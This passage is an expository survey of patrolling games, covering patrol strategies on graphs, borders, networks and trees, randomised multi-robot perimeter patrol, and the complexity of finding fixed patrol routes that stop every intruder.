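It also helps to discard dominated strategies. One strategy dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. A patroller gains nothing by standing in one room for three turns, because she could spend the middle turn next door and still catch every attack on the original room. This makes the room beside a dead end a poor target when *m* is at least 3. If she never stays put for three turns, any visit she makes to the dead end during an attack is accompanied by a visit to the room beside it during the same attack, so the intruder is at least as safe in the dead end.

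A single door can still affect the patroller's chance of interception when there is no Hamiltonian cycle. In one of Alpern and colleagues' examples, four rooms form a ring, an extra door joins two opposite rooms, and a fifth room opens off one of those two. When attacks take three turns, the patroller catches the intruder with probability 3/5. Without the extra door, the fifth room is three moves from the far end of the ring, and the probability drops to 1/2.

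### Why is a border harder to patrol than a ring?

A line of vertices is a natural model of a border with a limited number of crossing points. In 2011, Alpern and colleagues could solve the game on a line only when the line was short compared with the duration of the attack. Papadaki, Alpern and colleagues (2016), in *Patrolling a Border*, solved it for lines of every length, but needed five cases.

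The obvious patrol is to walk back and forth from a random starting point, but this neglects the ends. Alpern noticed the same problem at his daughter's swimming lesson. The teacher worked back and forth along a row of seven children, taking each for a short swim, so the girl at the end swam half as often as her neighbour. (He could not persuade the teacher.)

Suppose there are ten crossing points and an attack takes three turns. A patroller who only walks the full line catches an intruder in the middle with probability 1/3 but one at either end with probability 1/6. Papadaki and colleagues instead have the patroller walk the full line with probability 3/4 and, with probability 1/8 for each end, spend the whole shift pacing between the last two points there.

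| Patrol | Points 1 and 10 | Points 2 and 9 | Points 3 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full line only | 1/6 | 5/18 | 1/3 |
| With pacing at the ends | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The patroller can now guarantee catching the intruder with probability 1/4. The intruder can prevent her from doing better by attacking point 1, 4, 7 or 10 at random, since no patrol can reach two of them within three turns. On a ring of ten points, she would catch him with probability 3/10.

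In general, if *m* is at least 3 and the line has at least *m* + 3 points, the value is

*V* = *m*/(*n* + *m* − 1).

The patroller's strategy always has the same form. Most of the difficulty is in finding the intruder's, because his targets seldom fit evenly along the line. With 14 points and *m* = 5, he can find only three points that are five moves apart. Attacking one of them at random limits her chance of interception to 1/3, which is higher than the formula's value of 5/18, or about 0.28.

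To hold the patroller to 5/18, the attacker has to vary his starting time as well as his target. He chooses among 18 equally likely attacks. Points 1, 9 and 14 each have five, one starting on each of turns 1 to 5, and point 5 has three, starting on turns 2, 3 and 4. A patroller who stays at point 1 until turn 3 catches the three attacks that have begun there. She reaches point 5 on turn 7, in time for two more, but the attacks at point 9 are over before she gets there. If she leaves point 1 earlier, she catches fewer attacks there and more further on, but never more than five in total. Papadaki and colleagues needed five such patterns of attack to cover all the long lines.

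Timing can matter a good deal even on a short line. With six points, a shift of five turns and *m* = 3, Alpern and colleagues found a value of 3/8. In his best strategy, the intruder attacks the middle of the line only in the middle of the shift. If he had to make every starting turn equally likely at each point, the patroller could raise the probability of catching him to 13/30.

A commander might prefer to cut a border into two sectors and never send a patrol across the boundary. If the patroller can guarantee *V*<sub>1</sub> in one sector and *V*<sub>2</sub> in the other, she does best to choose between them so that an attack in either is equally likely to fail. This gives her

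*V*<sub>1</sub>*V*<sub>2</sub>/(*V*<sub>1</sub> + *V*<sub>2</sub>).

With ten points and *m* = 7, each half has a value of 7/8, so the patroller gets 7/16, the same as on the undivided line. But Papadaki and colleagues proved that dividing a long line avoids lowering the value in only a few cases, mostly when the line is two or three points longer than *m*. With 15 points and *m* = 7, the undivided line has a value of 1/3, and the best division gives 7/24, or about 0.29.

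### Patrols that have to end where they began

A patroller who leaves her car at one point has to come back to it, which can lower her chance of interception on a short shift. In the five-room example with the extra door, she catches the intruder with probability 3/5 in the one-off game. If her shift is three turns long and has to join up with the next one, the probability falls to 1/3, because three of the rooms are two moves from one another and she can't visit any two of them and return in time.

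A longer shift doesn't always help the patroller. On a ring of four rooms with *m* = 2, the value of the periodic game is 1/2 for a shift of four turns but only 9/20 for a shift of five. To return to her starting room after an odd number of turns on this ring, she must wait at least once, which reduces her coverage.

*Periodic Patrols on the Line and Other Networks* (Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki, 2018) solves this game on every graph when attacks last two turns and the shift has an even number of turns. A patroller who goes back and forth along one edge catches every two-turn attack at either end, so she only has to decide how often to choose each edge.

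The patroller gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weights of the edges at each vertex add up to at least 1 and the total weight, *W*, is as small as possible. She then chooses each edge with probability equal to its weight divided by *W*, which gives *V* = 1/*W*. In a triangle of rooms, each edge gets weight 1/2, so *W* = 3/2 and *V* = 2/3. A computer can find the weights quickly even on a large graph.

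If the shift has an odd number of turns, going back and forth along an edge doesn't return the patroller to her starting end in time to repeat the shift. She has to spend two turns in a row at one end, and an attack on the other end during those turns succeeds. A different walk is sometimes better. In the triangle with a shift of three turns, walking round the circuit still intercepts the attack with probability 2/3, which no mixture of back-and-forth patrols can match.

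Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki solved the game on a line for odd shifts. With six points and a shift of five turns, the value is 3/10, compared with 1/3 for an even shift. With seven points it is 1/4 in both cases, because the patroller can wait at the points where waiting helps most. The disadvantage of having to return to the start disappears as the shift gets longer. For attacks of more than two turns, exact results for the periodic game mainly cover convenient shift lengths, such as a whole number of laps of a ring.

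### What if any point can be attacked?

In the continuous version of the game, the intruder can attack any point of a network, such as a pipeline, at any time, and the patroller moves along the network at a speed of at most 1. The network has total length *μ* and an attack lasts for time *α*.

The limit from the ring still applies. If the intruder picks a point uniformly at random and attacks at a fixed time, the patroller can cover a length of at most *α* before the attack ends, so *V* is at most *α*/*μ*. Both players have infinitely many strategies, so a value isn't guaranteed to exist. Garrec (2016) proved in *Continuous Patrolling and Hiding Games* that this game has one, although his proof shows only that the intruder can get as close to it as he likes.

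The patroller reaches *α*/*μ* if she can tour the network without repeating any road. Such a tour exists when an even number of roads meet at every junction, in which case the network is called Eulerian. She starts at a random point on the tour and keeps going, as she did on the ring.

Many networks have junctions where an odd number of roads meet. In *Continuous Patrolling Games*, Alpern and colleagues patrol these networks with a tour that covers every road twice and has length 2*μ*. Suppose the tour's two visits to each point are at least *α* apart. Each visit catches the attack for a stretch of the patroller's possible starting points on the tour. Each stretch has length *α*, and the two don't overlap. She therefore catches the intruder with probability 2*α*/(2*μ*) = *α*/*μ*, the highest she can achieve.

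If the network has no dead ends, there is always a double tour that never turns back along the road it has just taken. The patroller must then complete a circuit to return to a point, so the tour is good enough whenever *α* is at most the length of the shortest circuit. For example, if four towns have a road of length 1 between every pair, the total length is 6 and the shortest circuit has length 3, so the value is 1/2 when *α* = 3.

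Bui and Lidbetter (2022), in *Optimal Patrolling Strategies for Trees and Complete Networks*, found a better patrol for longer attacks on this network. The patroller leaves out two roads that don't touch and goes round the loop formed by the other four. There are three such loops, and she chooses one with equal probability. For *α* = 4 she catches every attack on her loop. Each road is on two of the three loops, so she catches the intruder with probability 2/3, which is again *α*/*μ*. Bui and Lidbetter also proved that no patrol can reach *α*/*μ* for attacks longer than 4.

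Garrec found a similar break in the formula for the value on a network of two junctions joined by three roads of length 1. The value is *α*/3 for *α* up to 2. For *α* = 3, he proved that the intruder can limit the probability of capture to at most 11/12, whereas the formula would give 1.

### Dead ends and trees

A dead end forces the patroller to turn back. She then passes the points near it twice in quick succession and leaves them alone for a long time. One remedy is to wait at each dead end for a time *α*. With *l* dead ends, this lengthens the double tour to 2*μ* + *lα*, and her capture probability becomes

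*α*/(*μ* + *lα*/2).

Alpern and colleagues proved that this is the value on any network if *α* is no longer than the shortest circuit or twice the shortest dead-end road, which solves every network for sufficiently short attacks. For a straight road, the value is *α*/(*μ* + *α*), or 1/3 when the road has length 1 and *α* = 1/2. Joining the two ends to make a circle would raise it to 1/2. The straight-road formula also matches the one for a long border, since a line of *n* points has length *n* − 1.

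On a tree, which has no circuits, waiting can waste time. Alpern and colleagues instead send the patroller on extra trips round the outermost branches. To find these branches, imagine cutting the tree at a point. If one of the pieces has a total length of less than *α*/2, the point belongs to the outer part. Let *λ* be the total length of this outer part. By touring the tree once and the outer part once more, the patroller can visit every point twice at times at least *α* apart. The tour has length 2(*μ* + *λ*), so she guarantees

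*α*/(*μ* + *λ*).

For example, let a star have arms of length 6, 6, 2 and 1, and let *α* = 6. The outer part consists of both short arms and the last 3 units of each long arm, so *λ* = 9. The extra trips give the patroller 6/24 = 1/4, compared with 6/27 = 2/9 if she waits at every tip.

Alpern and colleagues proved that this patrol is best for some trees and conjectured that it is best for all trees. An earlier conjecture of theirs, that the value is *α*/(2*μ*) whenever *α* is at least the distance between the two furthest points, was wrong. When *α* = 6 on a star with arms of length 5, 1 and 1, this formula gives 6/14, but the value is 6/13.

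Bui and Lidbetter proved the newer conjecture for every tree. Their intruder starts at a random time in a long interval. He gives the outer branches twice as much probability per unit of length as the rest of the tree, and puts all of the branches' share on their tips. The patroller has to walk in and out of a branch to check its tips, which exactly cancels the advantage of going where attacks are more likely. So wherever she spends her time, she can't exceed the same average rate of interception, except for a small gain at the beginning and end of the interval. That gain matters less as the interval gets longer. To get within 0.01 of the value when *α* = 6, their proof uses an interval of 1,800 time units. An intruder with a deadline may not have that long, and the patroller could then do better than the formula.

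In 2022, Bui and Lidbetter wrote that the game was still unsolved for many networks when attacks are long. These networks have circuits, and the patroller can no longer keep her visits to each point far enough apart. The discrete game also has no general formula, and in 2011 Alpern and colleagues thought one was unlikely to exist. In August 2026, Mellor and colleagues started from the discrete game but changed the patroller's goal from catching the intruder before a deadline to finding him as soon as possible.

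## How is the patrol of a perimeter or a fence modelled?

If four robots circle a 100-metre fence so that one passes each point every 25 seconds, an intruder who can see them and needs 20 seconds to get through can always do so by starting just after one passes. *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus, 2011) works out how often such robots should turn back at random.

In their model, the robots follow a closed path divided into *N* segments. Each segment takes one time unit to cross, so segments are shorter on mud than on a road. The *k* robots stay *N*/*k* segments apart and face the same way. At each step they all go straight on with probability *p*, or all turn around with probability 1 − *p*. Turning takes τ time units, and a robot stays in its segment while it turns. The intruder chooses an empty segment and needs *t* time units to get through, so *t* is his detection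 window.

A robot cannot reach a distant segment without passing the nearer ones, so its chance of arriving in time falls with distance. Narrowing one gap between robots widens another, and the weakest segment will be in the wider gap. Equal gaps are therefore best, and the robots can keep them equal only by turning together, which requires reliable communication or a shared list of random numbers. Because the robots stay evenly spaced and turn together, their arrangement always looks the same apart from the direction they face. When a turn takes one time unit, the intruder therefore gains nothing by waiting and only has to choose a segment.

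### When does turning back help?

Let *d* be the number of empty segments between two neighbouring robots. On the fence, with segments one metre long, *d* = 24. Suppose the robots face right. In *t* time units, the robot at the left end of a gap can cross the first *t* segments. The robot at the right end has to turn first, so it can cross only the last *t* − τ. Between them they can reach every segment only if

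*t* ≥ (*d* + τ)/2.

If a turn takes one second, this means at least 13 seconds on the fence. An intruder who needs only 12 can always find a segment that neither robot can reach in time. If he needs 24 seconds or more, the fixed circuit catches him wherever he starts. If he needs between 13 and 23 seconds, as the 20-second intruder does, the fixed circuit leaves some segments unvisited in that time, while random turning gives every segment some protection.

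Agmon and colleagues give the lower bound first as (*d* + τ)/2 and then as (*d* + τ + 1)/2. The second version is a mistake, because the inequality they derive it from, *d* − (*t* − τ) ≤ *t* + 1, rearranges to *t* ≥ (*d* + τ − 1)/2. In that inequality *d* is the full spacing *N*/*k*, one more than the number of empty segments, so the corrected bound agrees with the first version. One of their computed cases also supports the first version. With 15 empty segments, *t* = 8 and τ = 1, they find a patrol that protects every segment, which the larger bound of 8.5 would rule out.

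### Finding the best probability

The algorithm first computes the capture probability in each segment as a function of *p*. It uses a Markov chain with two states for each segment, one for each direction a robot can face, and a final state for capture. Following the chain for *t* steps with *p* as an unknown gives one polynomial per segment.

A small case can be done by hand. Suppose there are five empty segments between robots, an attack takes four time units and a turn takes one. The left robot can reach segment 4 only by going straight on four times, which has probability *p*⁴. The right robot can reach it by turning and then going straight on twice, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*². The other segments work the same way:

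| Segment | Capture probability | *p* = 2/3 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)² | 0.74 | 1 |
| 2 | *p*² + 2*p*²(1 − *p*)² | 0.54 | 1 |
| 3 | *p*³ + (1 − *p*)*p*³ | 0.40 | 1 |
| 4 | *p*⁴ + (1 − *p*)*p*² | 0.35 | 1 |
| 5 | (1 − *p*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³*p* | 0.35 | 0 |

The algorithm then looks for the *p* that makes the lowest of these values as high as possible. This happens either where two of the polynomials' curves cross or at the peak of the lowest curve, so the algorithm only has to check those points. Here the best *p* is 2/3, where the curves for segments 4 and 5 cross. A higher *p* would reduce the value for segment 5, and a lower one would reduce the value for segment 4.

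The case with 15 empty segments and *t* = 8 shows the other possibility. Only the right robot can reach segment 9, by turning at once and then going straight seven times. This has probability (1 − *p*)*p*⁷, which peaks at 0.049 when *p* = 7/8. Agmon and colleagues' program gives 0.05.

The computing time grows no faster than the fourth power of *N*/*k*, so a long perimeter is no harder to solve than a short one with the same distance between robots. With *t* = 8, the lowest capture probability falls from 0.42 with 9 empty segments to 0.05 with 15. With 16 empty segments, the best *p* is above 0.8 for every *t* from 9 to 15, so the robots seldom turn. The weakest segment is then past the middle of the gap, closer to the robot facing away from it.

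In their 2008 version, Agmon and colleagues also compared three kinds of robot, using 16 segments and *t* = 12. If turning takes one time unit, the best *p* is 0.817, and if it takes no time, 0.822. A robot on rails has no front or back and moves right or left at each step. It should move to one particular side with probability 0.707, because a robot that chose either side with equal probability would stay near its starting point and rarely reach the middle of the gap.

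These patrols are the best only among those that use a single *p*. Robots that remembered how long ago they last turned might do better, but Agmon and colleagues say it is hard to prove whether they would. The model also treats every segment as equally valuable, so a perimeter with targets of different values needs the methods for general graphs.

### Better sensors, worse sensors and open fences

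If a robot can see *L* segments ahead, both limits on *t* fall by *L*. On the 100-metre fence, robots following the fixed circuit would catch the 20-second intruder every time if they could see four metres ahead. A museum or army base in this position would do better to buy longer-range sensors than to randomise its patrol.

If the robots sometimes miss an intruder, equal spacing and turning together are still best. Agmon and colleagues also model robots that see several segments ahead, but less reliably the further away a segment is.

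A fence with two ends is harder to protect than a closed loop. Agmon and colleagues have each robot move back and forth along its own section. If the 100-metre fence were a straight line, each of four robots would cover 25 segments, and the ends of a section would go unvisited for up to 48 seconds. A fixed patrol would therefore miss an intruder who needs 30 seconds to get through, though it would always catch him on the closed loop.

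The calculation is also longer for an open fence. On a loop, the capture probability depends only on how far the segment is from the robots. On an open fence, it also depends on where the robot is in its section, because the robot has to turn at the ends. A section of *d* segments therefore needs *d*² polynomials instead of *d*, and the algorithm finds a separate *p* for each position of the robot. But each polynomial holds only if *p* stays the same throughout the attack. The calculated capture probabilities would not apply to a robot that changed *p* each time it moved, so the result for open fences is less certain than the one for loops.

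### Intruders who know less

The best patrol against an informed intruder can do poorly against one who picks a segment at random. In the five-segment example, the patrol with *p* = 2/3 catches a random intruder with probability 0.47, while the fixed circuit does so with probability 0.8. Agmon, Sadov and colleagues proved in *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol* (2008) that the fixed circuit is always best against a random intruder. This is because a robot that goes straight on visits a new segment at every step, while one that turns loses time and then revisits old segments.

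They also proposed a compromise, called Combine, for intruders who have watched the patrol only briefly. It chooses *p* to make the average capture probability high and the differences between segments small, with a weight for each aim.

Sixty-eight computer science students tested the three patrols by playing the intruder in an online game against four simulated robots. The students always knew the spacing of the robots and how long an attack took. In the first stage, they saw only a still picture before choosing a segment. In the second, they watched five seconds of the patrol. In the third, they had three minutes to attack as often as they liked, and saw each time whether they had succeeded.

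The fixed circuit caught the most intruders in the first stage, although most students favoured the middle of the gap rather than choosing at random. When the students had watched for five seconds, the three patrols had similar average results. The compromise was the steadiest, with better worst results than the fixed circuit and better best results than the patrol designed for an informed intruder. In the third stage, the patrol designed for an informed intruder was clearly better than the compromise. The fixed circuit was not tested separately in that stage, but in two of the six games the compromise never turned, so it was identical to the fixed circuit. In those games it caught 30% or more of intruders over the whole three minutes, and about 20% when Agmon and colleagues left out the first 30 seconds.

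A fully informed intruder would never have been caught in those two games, so the students who were still caught after practice had made mistakes. The students also lost nothing when they were caught, and the game was part of their coursework. The results are good evidence that people quickly learn to exploit a fixed circuit, but they provide little evidence about intruders who have something to lose. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Uncertainty in Multi-Robot Patrol*, Agmon, Kraus and colleagues proposed several ways to put limits on an intruder's uncertainty about the weak points, and again tested the resulting patrols on people.

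A defender can also try to mislead an intruder who sees only part of the perimeter. *On the Power and Limitations of Deception in Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (2017) considers robots that try to look like a larger team in the part he can see. Robots that follow a fixed circuit at constant speed cannot keep up the deception, because a robot that leaves his view takes too long to return. If half of the 100-metre fence were visible and the robots could double their speed on the other half, four could look like five. Robots that turn at random can manage the deception without extra speed, but they can never appear to be twice their actual number.

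### Patrollers who leave from a base

*Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (Lin, 2020) takes an operations research approach. Patrollers leave a base, go once around the perimeter without turning back, and return. The defender chooses when to send them, up to an average of λ per time unit. The intruder can wait at one point for as long as he likes, watching the patrollers go by, before starting an attack that takes time *t*.

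On the 100-metre fence, a robot passes every 25 seconds on average, so an average of λ*t* = 0.8 robots pass during a 20-second attack. Lin's best schedule sends a robot with probability 0.8 every 20 seconds, choosing at random each time. A 20-second attack at any point on the fence covers exactly one of these possible visits, so the robots catch the intruder with probability 0.8 whenever he starts. Seeing one robot pass doesn't help him predict the next. The fence still has four robots on average but sometimes has five, so the base needs a spare.

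Hiding the robots would not raise this figure. An average of λ*t* robots pass during an attack whether or not they are hidden, and a second robot adds nothing if the first has already caught the intruder. The defender therefore does best when the number that pass varies as little as possible between attacks. If the robots left at completely random moments, at the same average rate, sometimes two or three would pass during an attack and sometimes none would, and the capture probability would drop to about 0.55.

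The same reasoning covers patrollers who notice an attack only with probability α. If *m* is the whole-number part of λ*t* and *r* is the remainder, the highest capture probability the defender can guarantee is

1 − *r*(1 − α)<sup>*m*+1</sup> − (1 − *r*)(1 − α)<sup>*m*</sup>.

Lin's method guarantees a higher capture probability than turning at random, but it assumes that the intruder sees only the point where he is waiting. With 12 empty segments and an attack of 11 time units, Agmon and colleagues' randomly turning robots guarantee a capture probability of 0.43. Robots sent from a base by Lin's method, passing each point equally often, would guarantee 11/13, or 0.85. If the intruder could see the whole perimeter, he would notice when the base had skipped a robot, attack in the gap, and always succeed.

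Lin also considers a defender with a fixed number of patrollers to use up. In his example, the defender has 40 patrollers for a 12-hour day, an attack takes 10 minutes, and the intruder can hide for about an hour. If the defender spreads the patrollers at random over the 72 ten-minute periods, with at most one per period, an attack meets a patroller with probability 0.56. An intruder who has just seen patrollers in five consecutive periods knows that fewer are left, but his risk of meeting one falls only to 0.52.

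Lin describes an earlier perimeter game, by Zoroa, Fernández-Sáez and Zoroa (2012), in which the patroller can inspect any point in each period without having to walk there, and the intruder can move along the perimeter during his attack. The model suits an operator switching between cameras better than a guard on foot.

### Two attacks, one after the other

In Agmon and colleagues' model, robots report an intruder and carry on patrolling. If a robot has to stop and deal with the intruder, the others have to cover for it, and a second intruder can take advantage. Sless Lin, Agmon and Kraus (2019), in *Multi-robot adversarial patrolling*, studied two intruders who want at least one of them to get in. The intruders choose in advance where and when each would attack, and the second attacks only if the robots catch the first. Sless Lin and colleagues rule out simultaneous attacks on the grounds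 that the pair would not accept the certain capture of one to get the other through, though an organised group might well accept it.

Suppose one of the four robots on the 100-metre fence stops. The other three should end up about 33 metres apart, so each moves at most about 8 metres. Until its neighbours come closer, the stopped robot has to watch part of the fence around it. The neighbours start 25 metres away on either side and can each cover only 20 metres during an attack, so the stopped robot must at first watch the remaining 10 metres. After five seconds, the neighbours are close enough that it no longer needs to.

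The robots reach their new positions fastest by going straight there, but this leaves some segments unvisited, and the second intruder can work out which ones. Sless Lin and colleagues therefore have each robot choose its path at random. If the robots know exactly when the second attack will come, two paths per robot are enough to catch the intruder with probability 1/2. If they know only a range of times, the guaranteed probability is 1/2, 1/3 or at least 1/4, depending on the range.

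With enough warning, the robots can catch the second intruder with probability above 1/2, which Sless Lin and colleagues call the most that any team can guarantee. He has already chosen his segment, so he cannot respond to the robots' movements. If the three robots space themselves evenly, shift the whole formation by a random distance and then circle in one direction, they will visit 60 of the 100 metres in 20 seconds and catch him with probability 0.6.

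When the second attack could come at any time, the robots must also randomise how long they take to regroup. Suppose they always reached their new positions 30 seconds after the first capture. The second intruder could start 10 seconds before that moment and finish 10 seconds after it. During his attack no robot could be more than 10 metres from its new position, so he would be safe midway between two of these positions, almost 17 metres from each.

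The problem is large because the robots can choose among several regrouping times and many paths. Sless Lin and colleagues shrink it by discarding dominated paths, which in one set of cases cut the number of paths from 21,745 to 3,355. They tested ten settings with three to eight robots and up to 84 segments. With a wide enough choice of regrouping times, the lowest capture probability during the changeover was 88–98% of what the smaller team could guarantee once it had settled. The robots chose the quickest regrouping time most often.

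## When can a fixed route stop every attack?

A patroller who repeats the same route catches every intruder, even one who knows the route, if she never stays away from a target for longer than its detection window. This return-time condition applies to every gap between visits, including the one between the last visit in one round and the first in the next. The walk back and forth along the line A–X–B met the condition when the windows were four turns.

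An intruder who can see the patroller will exploit any gap between visits that is too long, so Basilico and colleagues consider only fixed routes that leave no such gap at any target. Except in some degenerate cases, a patroller who cannot keep the intruder out does better by randomising.

If no fixed route can stop every attack, randomising cannot guarantee capture either, because every path that a random patrol might produce would have to meet the same condition. Drucker, Ho and colleagues prove in *Cyclic-Routing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* that if any endless path meets the condition, a repeating one does too. The patroller's situation at any moment depends only on where she is and how long ago she visited each target. There are finitely many such situations, so one must eventually recur, and she can keep repeating the stretch between its two occurrences.

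### Three targets around a centre

Kůr and colleagues give an example in which three targets, here called A, B and C, each lie one move from a central vertex X. If every window is six turns, the patroller can walk A, X, B, X, C, X and start again. The round takes six turns, so she always returns to each target in time to stop an attack.

Now suppose the window at A is four turns and the windows at B and C are eight. The map and the average window have changed little, but the old round no longer works because it leaves A unvisited for six turns. She can instead return to A after each visit to B or C, walking A, X, B, X, A, X, C, X. She then visits A every four turns and B and C every eight, so she again catches every intruder.

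Both routes use all of the patroller's time. Going from one target to another takes two turns, so she must make at least half of her trips to a target with a window of four turns, and at least a quarter to one with a window of eight. If the shares required for all the targets add up to more than one, no route can stop every attack.

But a total below one doesn't guarantee a route. Suppose the windows are 4, 6 and 100. The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/50, which leaves about 15% of her trips free. To protect A, she has to visit it on at least one of any two consecutive trips, so she must visit A right before and right after any trip to C. That makes three trips in a row without a visit to B, and B's window allows only two. So she can't visit C even once without leaving A or B unprotected, however long C's window is.

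Alpern and colleagues compare the patroller to a waiter who must return to each table, with the number of diners there determining how often. The problem is simpler when every window has the same length *d*. A valid route then exists exactly when the patroller can tour all the targets and return to her start within *d* turns. To see why, consider any valid route from some moment on, and let *v* be the target she takes longest to reach. When she reaches *v*, her previous visit there was at most *d* turns ago, and she has visited every other target since then.

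The patrol may also have to leave time for a response. Drucker and colleagues consider drones that watch sensitive areas and call in security forces. The time between scans plus the forces' response time must then be no longer than an intrusion takes. If an intrusion at each target of the star took eight turns and the response took two, the drone would have to return to each target at least every six turns.

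### Searching for a route

Basilico and colleagues first remove everything from the map except the targets. A patroller on a fixed route has no reason to linger between targets, so they assume she always takes a shortest path. They link two targets if some shortest path between them passes no other target, and give the link the length of that path. This removes X from the star and leaves a triangle with sides of length two.

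A solution is a list of targets that starts and ends at the same place, includes every target at least once, follows the links, and keeps the gap between visits to each target within that target's window. The problem is difficult because nobody knows in advance how long the list will be or how often each target will appear in it.

Their program builds the list one target at a time. Before adding a target, it checks whether the patroller could still reach each of the others in time if she went there directly afterwards. For a target she has not yet visited, it also allows for the trip back to the start. If no target passes the check, the program removes the last one it added and tries another.

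On the star with windows of 4, 8 and 8, the program might start at A and add B, which the patroller reaches on turn 2. It can't add C next, because she would not be back at A until turn 6, so it adds A, on turn 4. A second visit to B would also fail the check, because she could then reach C on turn 8 at the earliest and finish the round on turn 10. C would go at least ten turns between visits, and its window is eight. So the program adds C, on turn 6, and then A, on turn 8. The patroller is now back at her start and has visited every target, so the program checks the gaps between this round and the next. They are eight turns at both B and C, so it accepts the route.

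Basilico and colleagues tested several versions of the program on 1,000 random sites at each of nine sizes, from 3 to 500 targets, and stopped each run after ten minutes. The best version tried the least-visited target first and broke ties at random. With 500 targets, at least 90% of its runs finished in time, taking about 5.5 seconds on average. A version that tried targets in a fixed order hardly ever finished in time on large sites.

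Nearly all the runs that finished had found a route. The program needs only one successful sequence of choices to find a route, but to show that none exists, it has to rule out every sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially. Some impossible cases are easy to recognise. For example, the patroller can't protect two targets if the round trip between them is longer than both of their windows. A check before the search caught some of these cases and raised the share of finished runs by one to four percentage points. In most other cases without a route, the program couldn't finish in ten minutes, so a timeout is weak evidence about whether a route exists.

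The test was also easier than its size suggests. For a site with *n* targets, Basilico and colleagues drew each window uniformly at random from a range up to 2*n*² times the longest distance between two targets. A tour that visits each target once, going directly from one to the next, takes at most *n* times that distance. With 500 targets, the chance that a given window is too short for such a tour is only about one in a thousand. In roughly 60% or more of these sites, all 500 windows would have been long enough for any such tour to work. The results show that the program quickly finds routes when the windows are long, but they are much weaker evidence of how it performs when the windows are short.

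Even so, it makes sense to look for a fixed route first. On smaller sites that had a valid one, Basilico and colleagues' general method for memoryless patrols took about a thousand times as long as the search for a fixed route, and the patrols it found did not guarantee a capture.

### How hard is the problem?

In 2012, Basilico and colleagues classified the problem of deciding whether a valid route exists as NP-complete. In *The Cyclic-Routing UAV Problem is PSPACE-Complete*, Ho and Ouaknine (2014) proved that it is harder than that, unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal.

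NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. PSPACE contains NP, and a PSPACE-complete problem can be in NP only if the two classes are equal.

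The half of the 2012 argument that shows the route problem is NP-hard is sound. Suppose there are *n* targets, every link takes one turn, and every window is *n* turns. The patroller then has to visit each target exactly once in every *n* turns, so a valid route is a Hamiltonian cycle, and deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete.

The other half was to show that the route problem belongs to NP. The obvious proof that a route exists is the route itself, and a computer can check it by measuring the gaps. But the check takes polynomial time only if the route is not too long. Basilico and colleagues thought they had shown that whenever a valid route exists, there is one no longer than the longest window.

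Ho and Ouaknine refuted this with a site that has only four targets. The 2012 bound would allow at most 10 visits per round, but the shortest valid route has 11. They also describe a family of sites, devised by Daniel Bundala, on which the bound fails by a much wider margin.

One site in this family has 15 targets. The patroller must repeatedly walk from the top of the site to the bottom and return by a separate path, which takes 12 turns per lap. On the way down she passes groups of two, three and five targets, and has time to visit only one target in each group. The windows in these groups are two, three and five laps respectively, so she must visit the targets of each group in a fixed rotation. The combined pattern of visits repeats only after 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 laps, or 360 turns, although the longest window is 60 turns. With a fourth group of seven targets, each lap takes 16 turns and the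 shortest route that stops every attack takes 210 laps. As groups are added, the length of the route grows exponentially, while the number of targets grows only a little faster than the square of the number of groups.

In their 2012 proof, Basilico and colleagues wrongly claim that some target needs only one visit per round. If that were true, the round would be as long as the gap between visits to that target, and so no longer than its window. They start at the target with the shortest window and follow a valid route until the patroller has visited every target. They then argue that she can return to the start without revisiting the last new target. She can, but starting the round again there may make another gap too long. On the 15-target site, she has visited every target after five laps. In the group of two, she has visited the first target on laps 1, 3 and 5 and the second on laps 2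 and 4. If she starts again, she visits the first target on lap 6 and the second on lap 7, three laps after her last visit to it, although its window is two laps. This cannot happen when all windows are equal, and the bound is correct in that case.

The error affects the program as well as the theory. One optional rule makes the program drop any route longer than the longest window, so on the 15-target site it would drop every valid one. The rule raised the share of finished runs by at most two percentage points, so little would be lost by turning it off, but the program would still miss the valid routes. It also stops extending a route as soon as the patroller is back at her start and has visited every target. On a valid route through this site, that happens within ten laps, before the 30 laps are complete. The program would therefore reject the route and, if it ran to the end, wrongly report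 that none exists. Any route it does accept is valid, because it has checked all the gaps.

The length of the routes alone does not prove that the problem is outside NP, since there might be a shorter proof that a route exists. Ho and Ouaknine's main result makes this unlikely. They start from a known PSPACE-complete problem, which asks whether true-or-false settings can be chosen at every step, forever, so that they satisfy a set of logical conditions linking each step's settings to those of the next. They build a site where a drone's route represents these choices. The direction in which the drone crosses a group of targets stands for true or false. The drone has time to visit the target that represents a condition only if the chosen settings satisfy that condition, and tight windows force it to carry its settings over from one lap to the next. A valid route therefore exists exactly when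 suitable settings exist. The proof needs only one drone and travel times that are the same in both directions.

When one patroller cannot fully protect a site, the natural next question is how many patrollers it needs. Drucker and colleagues try to find the smallest number of drones that can protect every target. They run two programs in parallel. One searches for a valid set of routes, and the other tries to prove that there is none.

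### Is it easier to stop nearly every attack?

*Adversarial Patrolling with Drones* (Klaška, Kučera and Řehák, 2020) shows that accepting a very small risk does not make a good patrol easier to find. The paper uses the same kind of site as before, with *n* equally valuable targets, links that take one turn, and windows of *n* turns. If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the patroller can stop every attack. Otherwise, no patrol, random or fixed, can guarantee a capture probability above 1 − 1/*n*.

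With ten targets, the best guarantee is therefore either 100% or at most 90%. A method that always came within five percentage points of the best would reach at least 95% in the first case and at most 90% in the second, so its result would show whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. So finding a patrol whose guarantee is within 1/(2*n*) of the best is NP-hard. If each target is worth 1, deciding whether the patroller can keep the expected damage below such a threshold is also NP-hard. Klaška and colleagues studied drones that have to recharge, but the result also holds for patrollers that don't. *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* had already reported a similar limit on how closely a fast method can estimate the value of the game.

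The threshold shrinks as the site grows. With 100 targets, it is half a percentage point, which is probably smaller than the error in any estimate of the detection windows. These results do not rule out a fast method that always comes within five percentage points of the best patrol on a site of that size.

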